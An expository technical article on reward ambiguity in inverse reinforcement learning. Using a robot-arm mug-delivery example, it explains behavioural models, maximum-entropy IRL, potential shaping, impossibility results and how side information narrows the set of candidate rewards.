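# Resolving Reward Ambiguity in Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Side Information

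## What inverse reinforcement learning infers, and from what

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that infers what an agent is trying to achieve from its behaviour, usually recordings of an expert at work. It looks for a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each state, action or transition, that would explain the behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes the reward function and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. IRL suits tasks such as driving, which people perform easily but would struggle to turn into a formula. Many reward functions usually fit the same recordings, so the learner needs further assumptions or information to choose among them.

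### A mug, a laptop and a Markov decision process

The usual mathematical setting for both directions is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) uses a robot arm that delivers a coffee mug in a space containing a table, a laptop and a person. Each state is a list of 19 numbers giving positions and rotations. A simplified version with five positions is enough to introduce the vocabulary.

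The states are the places the mug can be: on the counter where it starts, above the laptop, beside the person, at the far corner of the table, and on the coaster where it should end up. The actions are the arm's possible moves. At the counter it has two, "straight" and "around"; everywhere else it can only carry on. Going straight takes the mug over the laptop and then to the coaster. Going around takes it past the person, then to the far corner, then to the coaster. The dynamics are the probabilities of reaching each next state from a given state and action. Every move succeeds here, though a real arm sometimes overshoots. The process is "Markov" because these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the mug got there.

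Suppose the person's reward function gives 10 for reaching the coaster, −4 for passing over the laptop, and 0 for everything else. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of a reward for each step of delay. The return of a trajectory is its discounted total:

G = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, going straight earns −4 + 0.9 × 10 = 5. The detour earns nothing for two steps and then 0.81 × 10 = 8.1, so it is the better path.

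A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. Its value function V(s) is the expected return from state s when following the policy. Its Q-function Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. If the arm goes straight or around with equal probability at the counter, the value of the counter is 6.55, halfway between the returns for those two actions, 5 and 8.1. An optimal policy always takes an action with the highest Q-value. The Q-function of an optimal policy is written Q∗, and here Q∗(counter, straight) = 5 and Q∗(counter, around) = 8.1.

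### The inverse problem

In inverse reinforcement learning, the learner infers the reward function from demonstrations, which are recorded sequences of states and actions produced by an expert. Stuart Russell (1998) posed the problem in an extended abstract, *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments*. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) formalised it as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour in a Markov decision process. The paper covers the case in which the learner is given the expert's entire policy, and the more realistic case in which it has only a finite set of trajectories.

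Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the learner generally also has to know the states and actions, because a policy maps states to actions. Some methods further assume that it knows the dynamics and the discount factor.

Copying the expert's policy directly would avoid the problem of inferring a reward. One reason to infer it anyway is to explain behaviour. Ng and Russell proposed IRL partly as a way to find out what a natural system is optimising, and lecture slides from McGill University (2024) give bee foraging and birdsong as examples.

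Another reason to infer the reward function is that it can transfer to new situations. If someone moves the laptop to the far corner of the table, a copied policy still takes the old detour, which now carries the mug over the laptop. A learner that has the reward function can plan again and go straight. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) notes more generally that a reward function remains a useful basis when a new agent's situation differs mildly from the old one, for example by having additional states. The benefit depends on having inferred the right reward, because a wrong one transfers just as readily.

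In other cases, the reward itself is of interest because the aim is to learn what a person wants. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) defines aligning a machine's values with a human's as a game in which the human and the robot both receive the human's reward, but the robot doesn't initially know what that reward is.

These purposes require different things of the inferred reward. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) proved that their algorithm performs close to the expert's level, measured by the expert's own unknown reward, even though it may never recover that reward. This guarantee is useful for imitation. Skalse and Abate are mainly concerned with people's preferences and intentions, so they need the inferred reward to be faithful to the real one, and matching the expert's performance does not establish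 that.

### Three models of how an expert behaves

Inferring a reward from behaviour requires an assumption about how rewards produce behaviour, called the behavioural model. Skalse and Abate count three such models as standard because most IRL algorithms use one of them.

The simplest model is optimality, which assumes that the expert only takes actions with the highest Q∗. Under this model, a single recording of the arm going straight would rule out the reward function above. People make mistakes, so this model is often too strict.

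Boltzmann rationality allows for mistakes and makes costly ones rarer:

P(a | s) = exp(β Q∗(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q∗(s, a′))

The sum runs over all actions a′ available in s, and the positive number β sets how reliably the expert chooses the best action. In the mug example, the expert has a 96% chance of going around when β = 1, but only a 58% chance when β = 0.1.

The maximum causal entropy model starts from a different objective. Entropy measures how unpredictable a choice is, and the expert in this model maximises expected return plus a bonus, with weight α, for the entropy of the policy at each step. The resulting policy has the same exponential form but uses a "soft" Q-function:

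P(a | s) = exp(Qsoft(s, a) / α) / Σ exp(Qsoft(s, a′) / α)

Qsoft(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + γ α log Σ exp(Qsoft(s′, a′) / α) ]

Here E is the average over the possible next states s′. An ordinary optimal Q-function uses the value of the best action at s′. The logarithm of summed exponentials replaces that maximum with a slightly larger value, which grows with the number of good actions available there. Skalse and Abate justify this on the grounds that someone who expects to make errors can sensibly choose a policy that leaves room for them. For example, a traveller may choose a direct train over a slightly faster route with several changes, because one missed connection would spoil the faster route.

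Boltzmann rationality and maximum causal entropy have similar formulas but can assign different probabilities to the same path. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) describes three equally good paths from A to B, two of which share their first stretch. A Boltzmann-rational driver chooses each of the two possible first moves half the time, so the separate path gets 50% and the other two get 25% each. The entropy-based model gives each path a third. On the return trip from B to A, the Boltzmann probabilities change even though the paths are still equally good.

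All of these are simplifications. Most IRL work assumes that people discount the future exponentially and are risk-neutral. Skalse and Abate cite a long line of behavioural research against both assumptions.

### Maximum-entropy IRL

The entropy-based model came out of an attempt to deal with ambiguity. Ziebart and colleagues described each path by its feature counts, such as miles of motorway or number of left turns, and assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of these features with unknown weights θ. Many distributions over paths reproduce the average feature counts of the demonstrations. They chose the one with the highest entropy, on the ground that any other would express preferences that the demonstrations do not require. When the dynamics are deterministic, this distribution has a simple form:

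P(τ | θ) = exp(G(τ)) / Z(θ)

The probability of a trajectory τ is proportional to the exponential of its return G(τ), and Z(θ) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Trajectories with equal returns are equally likely, and each additional unit of return multiplies the probability by about 2.7.

To fit the weights θ, the algorithm starts with a guess, computes the policy that the model predicts for it, and compares that policy's expected feature counts with the expert's. It raises the weights of features that the expert collects more of, lowers the weights of those the expert collects less of, and repeats until the counts match. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that when the reward is a weighted sum of features, this procedure also maximises the likelihood of the demonstrations. Expected return is the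 dot product of the weights and the expected feature counts, so a policy that matches the expert's counts earns the same expected return as the expert, whatever the true weights are.

The simple formula is exact only when each action has one possible outcome. For random outcomes, Ziebart and colleagues used an approximation that multiplies the formula by the transition probabilities. Gleave and Toyer warn that this can make the modelled agent seek risk. For example, an agent might choose between a gamble that returns 10 or −10 with equal probability and a safe option that returns 5. The approximation weights the gamble by the average of exp(10) and exp(−10), about 11,000, and the safe option by exp(5), about 148, so it predicts the gamble roughly 74 times as often as the safe option. The causal-entropy model with α = 1 compares the expected returns, 0 and 5, and favours the safe option by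 about 148 to 1. "Causal" means that each action's entropy depends only on what the agent knows when it acts, so randomness in the outcomes is not counted as randomness in the agent's choices.

Ziebart and colleagues tried the method on more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers. On 7,403 trips held back for testing, the predicted route shared an average of 78.8% of its distance with the real one, compared with 77.3% for a Boltzmann-type model and 72.4% for choosing the fastest route. The gain over the Boltzmann-type model was small but statistically significant. Because the test compared routes, it gives some reason to trust the model's predictions of where drivers go, but much less reason to read its learned reward as what the drivers cared about.

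The mug example shows how different rewards can explain the same demonstrations. Suppose the arm's demonstrator went around in nine trips out of ten. Delivery still earns a reward of 10, but the penalty p for passing over the laptop and the bonus b for passing beside the person are now unknown. The returns are 9 − p for going straight and 8.1 + b for going around. Odds of nine to one require a difference of log 9, about 2.2, so p + b must be about 3.1. The demonstrations don't determine how to divide the 3.1 between p and b, because a person who dislikes risk to the laptop would produce the same recordings as a person who likes the mug brought close.

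Maximum entropy determines the policy here, which goes around the table 90% of the time. This policy is the least committed one, in the sense that it adds no preference beyond those needed to match the expert. *Task-Guided IRL in POMDPs that Scales* (Djeumou, Ellis and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar phrase, "least-committal policy". But the policy being least committed is no evidence about the expert's motives. An algorithm that starts with both reward weights at zero and increases the likelihood step by step will stop at about 1.55 for each, because it changes both by equal amounts. If the true reward depended only on the laptop, and someone then puts the laptop away, the long way around the empty table still scores higher under the learned reward.

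Gleave and Toyer defend the principle formally on the grounds that the maximum-entropy distribution minimises the expected prediction loss when an adversary may pick the true distribution from all those consistent with the data. This is a good reason to use the principle for prediction under uncertainty, but using it does not reduce the uncertainty about the reward. Bayesian IRL represents that uncertainty explicitly by returning a probability distribution over reward functions instead of a single one. Gleave and Toyer reported in 2022 that Bayesian IRL had worked only in relatively simple environments, while entropy-based methods had scaled to simulated robots with continuous movements. Hwang and colleagues still train on the exponential-of-return likelihood, with a neural network in place of the weighted sum, and add further information to it.

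### Side information

Side information is anything the learner is told about the reward or the task beyond the original demonstrations. Wen, Papusha and Topcu (2017), in *Learning from Demonstrations with High-Level Side Information*, used the term for task requirements that an expert can state outright, such as "grasp an object without touching anything else", and wrote these requirements in temporal logic. They argued that a policy can match the demonstrations' features and still conflict with a requirement that was not explicit in the trajectories, especially in states the expert did not visit.

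Side information can enter the inference in four ways. It can be more data, such as the same expert's behaviour in a second environment or choices between pairs of trajectories. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) provides a framework for working out when combining such data leaves fewer candidate rewards. Side information can also be a restriction on rewards, such as a rule that reward depends only on the state, or a prior over them, such as a judgement that large bonuses for passing near people are unlikely. It can be a required invariance, as when Hwang and colleagues use a language model to turn an instruction like "Stay away from the laptop" into a list of state components that should not affect the reward. Or it can be a constraint on the policy, as when Djeumou and colleagues require the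 learned policy to satisfy a stated task requirement with at least a chosen probability.

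## Finding which reward functions the demonstrations leave open

It helps to identify the ambiguity set before adding side information to narrow it. This set contains every reward function that would have produced the observed behaviour under the assumed behavioural model, which describes how the demonstrator's reward function determines their actions. Some of these reward functions lead to identical behaviour in the demonstration environment, so more demonstrations there could not distinguish them. Others remain only because the demonstrations are few or all show the same kind of situation. The set is larger if the learner doesn't know the behavioural model, because different reward functions can explain the same actions under different models.

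*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) separates "representational" ambiguity, such as the choice of units for the reward, from "experimental" ambiguity, which better-chosen observations can reduce. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) adds the ambiguity that comes from not knowing how rational the demonstrator is.

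### Rewards that produce identical behaviour

Suppose that the learner knows the environment and the expert's entire policy, and that the expert acts optimally. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* characterised the rewards that remain possible. Amin and Singh restate the condition for a reward R that assigns one number to each state. A policy π is optimal if and only if, for every action a,

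(Pπ − Pa)(I − γPπ)⁻¹R ≥ 0

Here Pπ is the matrix of transition probabilities when the agent follows π, Pa is the matrix when it takes action a in every state, and I is the identity matrix. The product (I − γPπ)⁻¹R gives the value of each state under π. Multiplying it by Pπ − Pa gives the difference in expected next-state value between following π and taking a. The condition therefore requires that taking a for one step and then returning to π does not improve on π from any starting state.

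In the mug example, the arm has a choice only at the counter, so the condition reduces to one inequality. Write L, N, K and D for the rewards for reaching the laptop, the person, the far corner and the coaster. Going around is optimal when

N + 0.9K + 0.81D ≥ L + 0.9D

The reward used earlier, with L = −4 and D = 10, satisfies this condition. So does a reward of 1 for passing the person and nothing for delivering the mug. A reward of zero everywhere satisfies it in any environment and for any policy, because both sides are then zero and every policy is optimal.

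*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* treated this degeneracy as a key issue and proposed choosing the reward that best separates the observed policy from its alternatives. That rule selects a single reward, but the algorithm's designer chose to prefer a wide separation, and that choice adds no evidence about the expert.

### Scaling, shaping and redistribution

Another way to describe the ambiguity set is to list the changes to a reward that leave behaviour the same. The simplest is positive scaling, which multiplies every reward by the same positive number. An optimal agent behaves the same whether its reward is in dollars or cents. Amin and Singh prove that adding a constant to every state's reward doesn't change behaviour either. Rewards of (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) for four states therefore give an agent the same incentives, because subtracting 1 from each reward in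 the first set and dividing by 3 produces the second.

Their proof covers agents that collect rewards forever. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, notes that constant shifts are harmless only if the length of an episode is fixed or otherwise controlled. The mug's trip ends at delivery, and going around takes one more step than going straight. Subtracting 4 from every step's reward lowers the return for going straight from 5 to −2.6 and the return for going around from 8.1 to −2.74, so the arm should now go straight.

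Potential shaping makes a less obvious change. It starts with a potential Φ, which assigns an arbitrary number to each state and zero to any state where the episode ends. The new reward is

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

An agent moves along a chain from A to B to C, where the episode ends. The reward is 0 for the first step and 1 for the second, and γ is 0.9. The potential is 2 at B and 0 at A and C. The shaped reward is 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 for the first step and 1 − 2 = −1 for the second. The return from A is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 under the original reward and 1.8 − 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 under the shaped one.

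The original reward suggests that the agent wants to reach C, while the shaped version suggests that it enjoys arriving at B and dislikes leaving. The returns are equal because the agent gains an extra 1.8 on entering B and loses 2 one step later, which discounting reduces to 1.8. Shaping doesn't change choices made at B either. If B had a second exit with a reward of 0.5, shaping would lower that reward to −1.5, which is still half a point worse than the exit to C. More generally, Skalse and colleagues show that shaping lowers the return of every complete trajectory by the potential of its starting state. All the options available in a state therefore lose the same amount, so their ranking stays the same.

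In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved that shaping preserves optimal policies. They also showed that, without further assumptions about the environment, any change other than shaping or a positive linear transformation may lead to suboptimal policies. An IRL learner can often make such assumptions, for example when it knows the dynamics of the one environment where it observed the expert. More rewards can then fit the behaviour than these two transformations allow.

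Successor redistribution, one of the changes that depend on the dynamics, moves reward between the possible next states of an action while keeping the action's expected reward the same. Suppose a move of the arm succeeds with probability 0.8 and overshoots with probability 0.2. A reward of 5 for success and 0 for overshooting has an expected value of 4, and so does a reward of 0 for success and 20 for overshooting. An agent that maximises expected return chooses the same actions under both, even though the second gives reward only for overshooting. Redistribution can also assign any reward to transitions that never happen. This redistribution is impossible if the learner assumes that reward depends only on the current state and action, as many papers do.

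### What noisy behaviour determines

Skalse and colleagues proved that two rewards give a Boltzmann-rational expert the same policy exactly when a combination of potential shaping and successor redistribution turns one reward into the other. They proved the same for an expert who follows the maximum causal entropy model. Skalse and Abate state both results for any dynamics, discount factor and noise level, provided the learner knows them.

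The reason is easiest to see for Boltzmann rationality. Taking the logarithm of the ratio of two action probabilities gives

log P(a | s) − log P(b | s) = β(Q∗(s, a) − Q∗(s, b))

If the learner knows β, the policy therefore determines how much better one action is than another in the same state, but not the overall level of the Q-values there. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) gives the same explanation for the entropy-based model, in which raising the values of all actions in a state by the same amount leaves the policy unchanged. One number per state remains free, and these numbers form the potential.

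Once the learner has chosen those levels, it can compute the expected reward for taking action a in state s, which is Q∗(s, a) minus the discounted expected value of the next state. This equation contains only the expected reward, so it doesn't determine how the reward is divided among the possible next states. The same argument applies to maximum causal entropy, with the soft Q-function in place of Q∗.

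Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, give an explicit formula for the entropy-based model, with reward depending on the state and action. For any function v of the state, the reward

R(s, a) = α log π(a | s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

produces exactly the policy π and has v as its value function. They also explain the result by counting. With 100 states and four actions in each, the reward consists of 400 numbers. The policy supplies only 300 independent ones, because the four probabilities in each state must add up to one. The remaining 100 are the values of v.

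The formula can produce strange rewards. Suppose α is 1 and v is zero everywhere for the demonstrator who goes around the table in nine trips out of ten. The reward for choosing "around" is then log 0.9, about −0.1, and the reward for choosing "straight" is log 0.1, about −2.3. Everything afterwards earns zero, including delivering the mug, yet this reward predicts the recorded behaviour perfectly. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* uses such a log-policy reward to represent all the rewards that fit. This is convenient for estimation, but it gives no reason to think that the demonstrator doesn't care about delivering the mug.

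Economists met the same problem in dynamic discrete choice, a field that infers people's preferences from sequences of decisions. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) traces the result for state-action rewards to Magnac and Thesmar's 2002 work. According to the note, assuming that reward depends only on the state identifies it up to an added constant if every non-constant potential would make the shaped reward depend on the action, and so break the assumption.

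The mug example fails this test. At the counter, shaping adds 0.9Φ(laptop) − Φ(counter) to the reward for going straight and 0.9Φ(person) − Φ(counter) to the reward for going around. If the laptop and the person have the same potential, these amounts are equal and the shaped reward still depends only on the state. The other potentials can take any value, except at the coaster, where the potential must be zero. Restricting the reward to depend only on the state can therefore leave much of the ambiguity in place, depending on which choices the environment offers.

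If the learner knows the noise level, noisy demonstrations also determine the scale of the reward. At β = 1 the expert in the original mug example goes around 96% of the time, and doubling all the rewards would raise this to 99.8%. If β is unknown, the learner can't distinguish the original rewards from doubled rewards with β halved, since both give 96%. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* notes this trade-off between reward scale and noise scale. Not knowing β does fairly little harm. Skalse and Abate prove that a learner who assumes the wrong β for a Boltzmann-rational expert still infers a reward that ranks all policies correctly in that environment.

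### What optimal behaviour determines

An optimal expert provides less information than a noisy one, because optimal choices show which action is best but not by how much. In the mug example with an unknown laptop penalty p and person bonus b, nine detours in ten trips implied that p + b was about 3.1. If the demonstrator always takes the detour and the learner assumes these choices are optimal, the recordings imply only that p + b is at least 0.9, so penalties of 1 and 1,000 both fit.

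Skalse and colleagues describe all the rewards that fit an optimal policy as optimality-preserving transformations of the true reward. To construct one, choose any function Ψ of the state to serve as the new value function. Then choose any reward R′ for which

E[R′(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

with equality exactly when a was optimal in s under the true reward. The equality ensures that the old optimal actions achieve the new value, and the inequality ensures that every other action falls short. How far short is up to whoever constructs the reward. Positive scaling, shaping and redistribution are all special cases.

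This result assumes that the expert takes every optimal action at least some of the time. Every action is optimal under the zero reward, so a single action that the expert never takes is enough to rule that reward out. The condition in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* is weaker because it allows the expert to pick one of several equally good actions and always take it, so the zero reward remains possible. Under Boltzmann rationality or maximum causal entropy, an expert with the zero reward would choose uniformly at random, which the recordings would soon contradict.

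### Situations that the demonstrations do not cover

The theorems for policies assume that the learner knows what the expert would do in every state, but real recordings are finite and often cover a narrow range of situations. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and leave open how much information a data set of a given size contains.

Suppose a robot carries mugs through rooms with different layouts, and its reward is a weighted sum of two features. The first is 1 if the route stays far from a laptop and 0 otherwise. The second is 1 if the route passes near a person and 0 otherwise. In every recorded room, the demonstrated route has both features, (1, 1), and the only alternative has neither, (0, 0). As in maximum-entropy IRL, the probability of a route is proportional to the exponential of its reward.

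Someone who cares only about the laptop might have weights (2, 0), someone who only wants the mug brought close might have (0, 2), and someone who cares equally about both might have (1, 1). All three sets of weights give the demonstrated route a reward of 2 and the alternative a reward of 0, so the demonstrated route has probability e²/(e² + 1), or 0.881, under each. The predictions differ in a new room where one route is far from both the laptop and the person, with features (1, 0), and the other is near both, with features (0, 1).

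| Weights (laptop, person) | Probability of the demonstrated route in the recorded rooms | Probability of the route far from the laptop in the new room |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 0.881 | 0.881 |
| (0, 2) | 0.881 | 0.119 |
| (1, 1) | 0.881 | 0.5 |

A million more recordings from the old rooms would show very precisely that the weights add up to 2, but not how to divide that 2 between the laptop and the person, because the two features always appeared together. Recordings from the new room would help quickly. If the expert took the route far from the laptop on all ten of ten trips there, that would be almost 300 times as likely under (2, 0) as under (1, 1). Recordings from new rooms can therefore resolve ambiguity caused by gaps in coverage, unlike ambiguity caused by potential shaping, which would remain even if the learner knew what the expert did in every room.

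Having few demonstrations causes a further problem. If each demonstration from the old rooms has a 0.881 probability of following the more likely route, there is a 28% chance that all ten do. If they do, the likelihood keeps rising as the sum of the weights grows, so maximum likelihood has no finite answer. The learner would need a prior or a limit on the weights, and the sum it reports would depend heavily on that choice.

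Even unlimited recordings of an optimal expert may leave some states unvisited. Amin and Singh count a reward as consistent with a recorded trajectory if at least one optimal policy under that reward takes the recorded actions in the visited states. The policy can do anything elsewhere. Skalse and colleagues add the qualification that the rewards for moving from visited to unvisited states must be low enough that leaving the recorded path is no better than following it. If an arm always goes around the table, its recordings show that the laptop route is no better than the detour, but not how bad that route is.

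Noisy experts eventually try every action, so unlimited recordings cover every state the agent can reach. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the characterisation to continuous states and actions in episodes of fixed length, where rewards for events the expert has zero probability of encountering also remain free. A finite data set may miss rare actions, however. In the original mug example with β = 3, the expert would pass over the laptop about once in 11,000 trips, so a data set of a few hundred trips would probably look just like one from an optimal expert.

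### Not knowing how a person turns wishes into actions

So far the learner has known the behavioural model. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets up the problem more broadly, treating behaviour as the result of a person's rewards, discount factor and beliefs about what will happen. In general, one cannot recover all three from behaviour without further restrictions.

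The mug example shows how the discount factor affects the answer. Under the entropy-based model with α = 1, nine detours in ten trips imply that

p + b = 2.2 + 10γ(1 − γ)

This is 3.1 when γ is 0.9 and 4.7 when γ is 0.5. An impatient demonstrator needs a stronger motive to take the slower route, so the learner infers different preferences from the same recordings depending on how patient it assumes the demonstrator is.

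A learner can mistake beliefs for preferences in the same way. Suppose the demonstrator doesn't mind moving a mug over a laptop in itself, but believes that one such trip in ten ends in a spill with a penalty of 31, for an expected penalty of 3.1 per trip. A learner who knows that the arm never spills, and assumes that the demonstrator knows it too, would attribute the detours to a dislike of the laptop route itself. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* makes the general point that when a model omits relevant parts of the state, the reward it learns can reflect the person's beliefs and constraints.

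With a known reward and some restrictions on the form beliefs can take, one can sometimes estimate a person's beliefs from their behaviour, instead of estimating the reward. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* mentions a server in a game, for whom it is reasonable to assume a reward of 1 for winning and 0 otherwise. This works because the rules of the game supply information about the reward, and such information is rarely available for everyday behaviour.

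### Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility result

Armstrong and Mindermann study the case where the behavioural model is completely unknown. They call any function from rewards to policies a "planner", so a planner contains all of a person's rationality and biases. The learner has to split the observed policy into a planner and a reward. They assume the learner knows the environment and the policy perfectly, so limited data causes no problems.

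Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward, some planner maps that reward to that policy. The proof uses a planner that ignores its input and always returns that policy. So without an assumption about planners, behaviour cannot rule out any reward. Recordings from more environments may not help, because a planner can be chosen to fit the behaviour in those as well.

A natural response is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. They then construct three degenerate explanations of any policy:

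- The person has a reward of zero everywhere and a planner that always returns the observed policy.
- The person gets a reward of 1 for each action that the policy takes and 0 for any other, and greedily maximises the immediate reward.
- The person has the negative of that reward and greedily minimises it.

All three degenerate explanations are short. If a planner and a reward explain the policy, a program can generate the policy by running the planner on the reward. A degenerate explanation needs only that program and a few extra instructions, so it is longer than the shortest explanation by at most a constant. The constant depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann require a language in which operations such as negation and finding a maximum are short to write.

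They also show that simplicity does little to determine the sign of the reward. Reversing the reward and adding a planner that reverses it back produces the same behaviour, and the explanation is almost the same length. In the mug example, the reversed explanation is that the person hates receiving coffee, enjoys seeing mugs above laptops and reliably does what is worst for them. If the reversal added ten bits, a prior that halves the probability of an explanation for each extra bit would favour the ordinary version about a thousandfold. But the number of extra bits depends on the language the explanations are written in, and the proof doesn't guarantee that the true explanation is the shorter one.

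Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that any explanation people would accept as reasonable is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones. They base this partly on how detailed human biases are. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person's planner would have to include such differences. They add that people disagree about what counts as rational, both between and within cultures, so a particular split into planner and reward contains information about whoever made it.

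The conjecture is the weakest part of the argument. If people's brains work by applying something like a planner to something like a reward, the shortest program that generates their behaviour might do the same. The reasonable explanation would then be about as simple as the degenerate ones, and the proofs don't rule this out. Even then, the learner would need a reason other than simplicity to choose the reasonable explanation.

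Another objection is that the same argument seems to imply that simplicity cannot pick out the laws of physics, yet physicists use it with great success. One can also split the history of the universe into physical laws and initial conditions in many ways, including a degenerate one in which the "law" is a list of everything that happens. A possible answer is that physical laws plausibly exist, whereas it is doubtful that a person has one reward function that drives all their behaviour, so the shortest account of what people do may not involve rewards at all. This answer supports the conclusion about simplicity, but it also makes it less clear what "true" reward IRL should recover.

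Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the learner needs "normative assumptions", which are assumptions about rewards or planners that it cannot derive from observation alone. People constantly judge one another's wishes and mistakes, and their judgements often agree, which suggests that they share such assumptions. Boltzmann rationality is a very restrictive normative assumption because it treats systematic biases as random noise. Armstrong and Mindermann point to a promising intermediate method that starts with a noisily rational planner and adapts it to fit a systematically irrational agent. Skalse and Abate report that a 2019 study by Shah and colleagues learned the behavioural model and the reward in two separate steps and found significant practical difficulties.

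Side information has the same problem. The demonstrator's instruction to keep the mug away from the laptop is evidence against the reversed reward only if the learner assumes that people generally ask for what they want. Someone who reliably acted against their own interests might also give instructions that go against those interests.

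## Deciding whether the remaining ambiguity matters

Whether the remaining ambiguity matters depends on what the learned reward is for. It is harmless if every reward function that still fits the evidence leads to the same answer for that use. If the detour is best under every laptop penalty that remains possible, someone who only wants to know which way to send the mug doesn't need the exact penalty.

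### When every candidate gives the same answer

The demonstrator went around the table in nine trips out of ten. From this we can infer only that the laptop penalty p and the person bonus b add up to about 3.1. The rewards table shows three of the rewards that fit, with the return each gives to the two routes. Its last column assumes that someone has put the laptop away, so the penalty no longer applies.

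| Penalty p and bonus b | Laptop on the table: straight, around | Laptop put away: straight, around |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 and 0 | 5.9, 8.1 | 9, 8.1 |
| 1.55 and 1.55 | 7.45, 9.65 | 9, 9.65 |
| 0 and 3.1 | 9, 11.2 | 9, 11.2 |

With the laptop on the table, going around is better by 2.2 under all three rewards, so the ambiguity doesn't affect the choice. With the laptop put away, going straight is better under the first reward, and going around is better under the other two.

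The regret from such a disagreement is the true reward lost by acting on the learned reward instead of the true one. If the first row is true and the robot acts on the second, it takes a needless detour and loses 0.9. If the third row is true and the robot acts on the first, it goes straight and loses 2.2. A robot that cannot tell which row is true can limit its loss to 0.9 by going around, which may be acceptable.

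Skalse and colleagues turn this comparison into a general test. They treat a data source as a function f that takes a reward and returns data, such as the policy an expert with that reward would follow. Rewards that produce the same data form a group, and the groups together partition the set of all rewards. Unlimited data tells the learner which group contains the true reward, but nothing about where in the group it is. An application is also a function, g, which might take a reward and return the best route. It partitions the rewards in the same way. The data source suffices for the application when, for all rewards R₁ and R₂,

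f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

This means each of the data source's groups lies entirely inside one of the application's groups. In the mug example, each of the data source's groups is a line along which p + b is constant. With the laptop on the table, the best route changes at p + b = 0.9, and none of these lines crosses that boundary. With the laptop put away, the best route changes at b = 0.9, which every line crosses.

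The test also shows when a better algorithm cannot help. Two rewards with the same Q-function share everything computed from it, including the Boltzmann-rational policy. So if the Q-function is too ambiguous for some purpose, every policy derived from it is too ambiguous as well.

Skalse and colleagues show that error-free comparisons of outcomes can be insufficient for finding the best policy when outcomes are random. Suppose a person ranks delivering the mug above leaving it at the far corner, and leaving it there above spilling it. Rewards of 10, 4 and 0 fit this ranking, and so do 10, 6 and 0. An action that delivers the mug half the time and spills it half the time is worth 5, so it is better than leaving the mug at the far corner under the first set of rewards and worse under the second. Comparisons with Boltzmann-distributed errors are sufficient, because the learner can infer the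 size of the reward differences from how often errors occur. This advantage depends on the errors having exactly the assumed form and on the learner having enough data to estimate their frequency.

### Adding a second source

When side information gives a learner a second source, the learner can keep only the rewards that fit both sources, so the new ambiguity set is the intersection of the two old ones. Suppose the demonstrator says they don't mind whether the mug passes near them. If the learner takes this to mean b = 0, the lines p + b = 3.1 and b = 0 meet at a single point, where the penalty is 3.1.

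Skalse and colleagues prove that if neither source's partition is at least as fine as the other's, combining the two sources leaves strictly less ambiguity than using either alone. Q-values and the total returns of complete episodes are such a pair. Potential shaping changes Q-values, but successor redistribution does not. Episode returns are unaffected by some kinds of shaping, but they reveal how reward depends on the next state. Combining the sources must split some groups of rewards, but it may not split the group that contains the true reward. Most sources also appear to leave similar ambiguity in a fixed environment, so Skalse and colleagues suggest combining data from several environments.

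An intersection that is small when the expert's policies are known exactly can be large when they are estimated from a finite number of recordings. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives an example with two states, where the true reward is 0 in the first and 1 in the second. In one environment, the expert's actions have no effect on the next state. In another, a single action in a single state has a slight effect. A learner that knows both policies exactly can determine the reward up to an added constant. But an expert who wanted to avoid the second state would behave almost the same as the true expert in each environment, so the negative of the true reward fits nearly as well. A learner with finite recordings might choose it, and would then do badly in a third environment where actions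 have a larger effect.

### The best policy or the whole ranking

Two rewards can have the same best policy but rank the others differently. Suppose the arm has a third route, which passes over a stack of papers. The first reward gives returns of 8 for going around, 5 for the laptop route and 1 for the papers route. The second gives 8, 1 and 5. An optimal expert always goes around under both, so recordings of it cannot distinguish them. A Boltzmann-rational expert with β = 1 would choose the laptop route about 55 times as often as the papers route under the first reward, and the reverse under the second.

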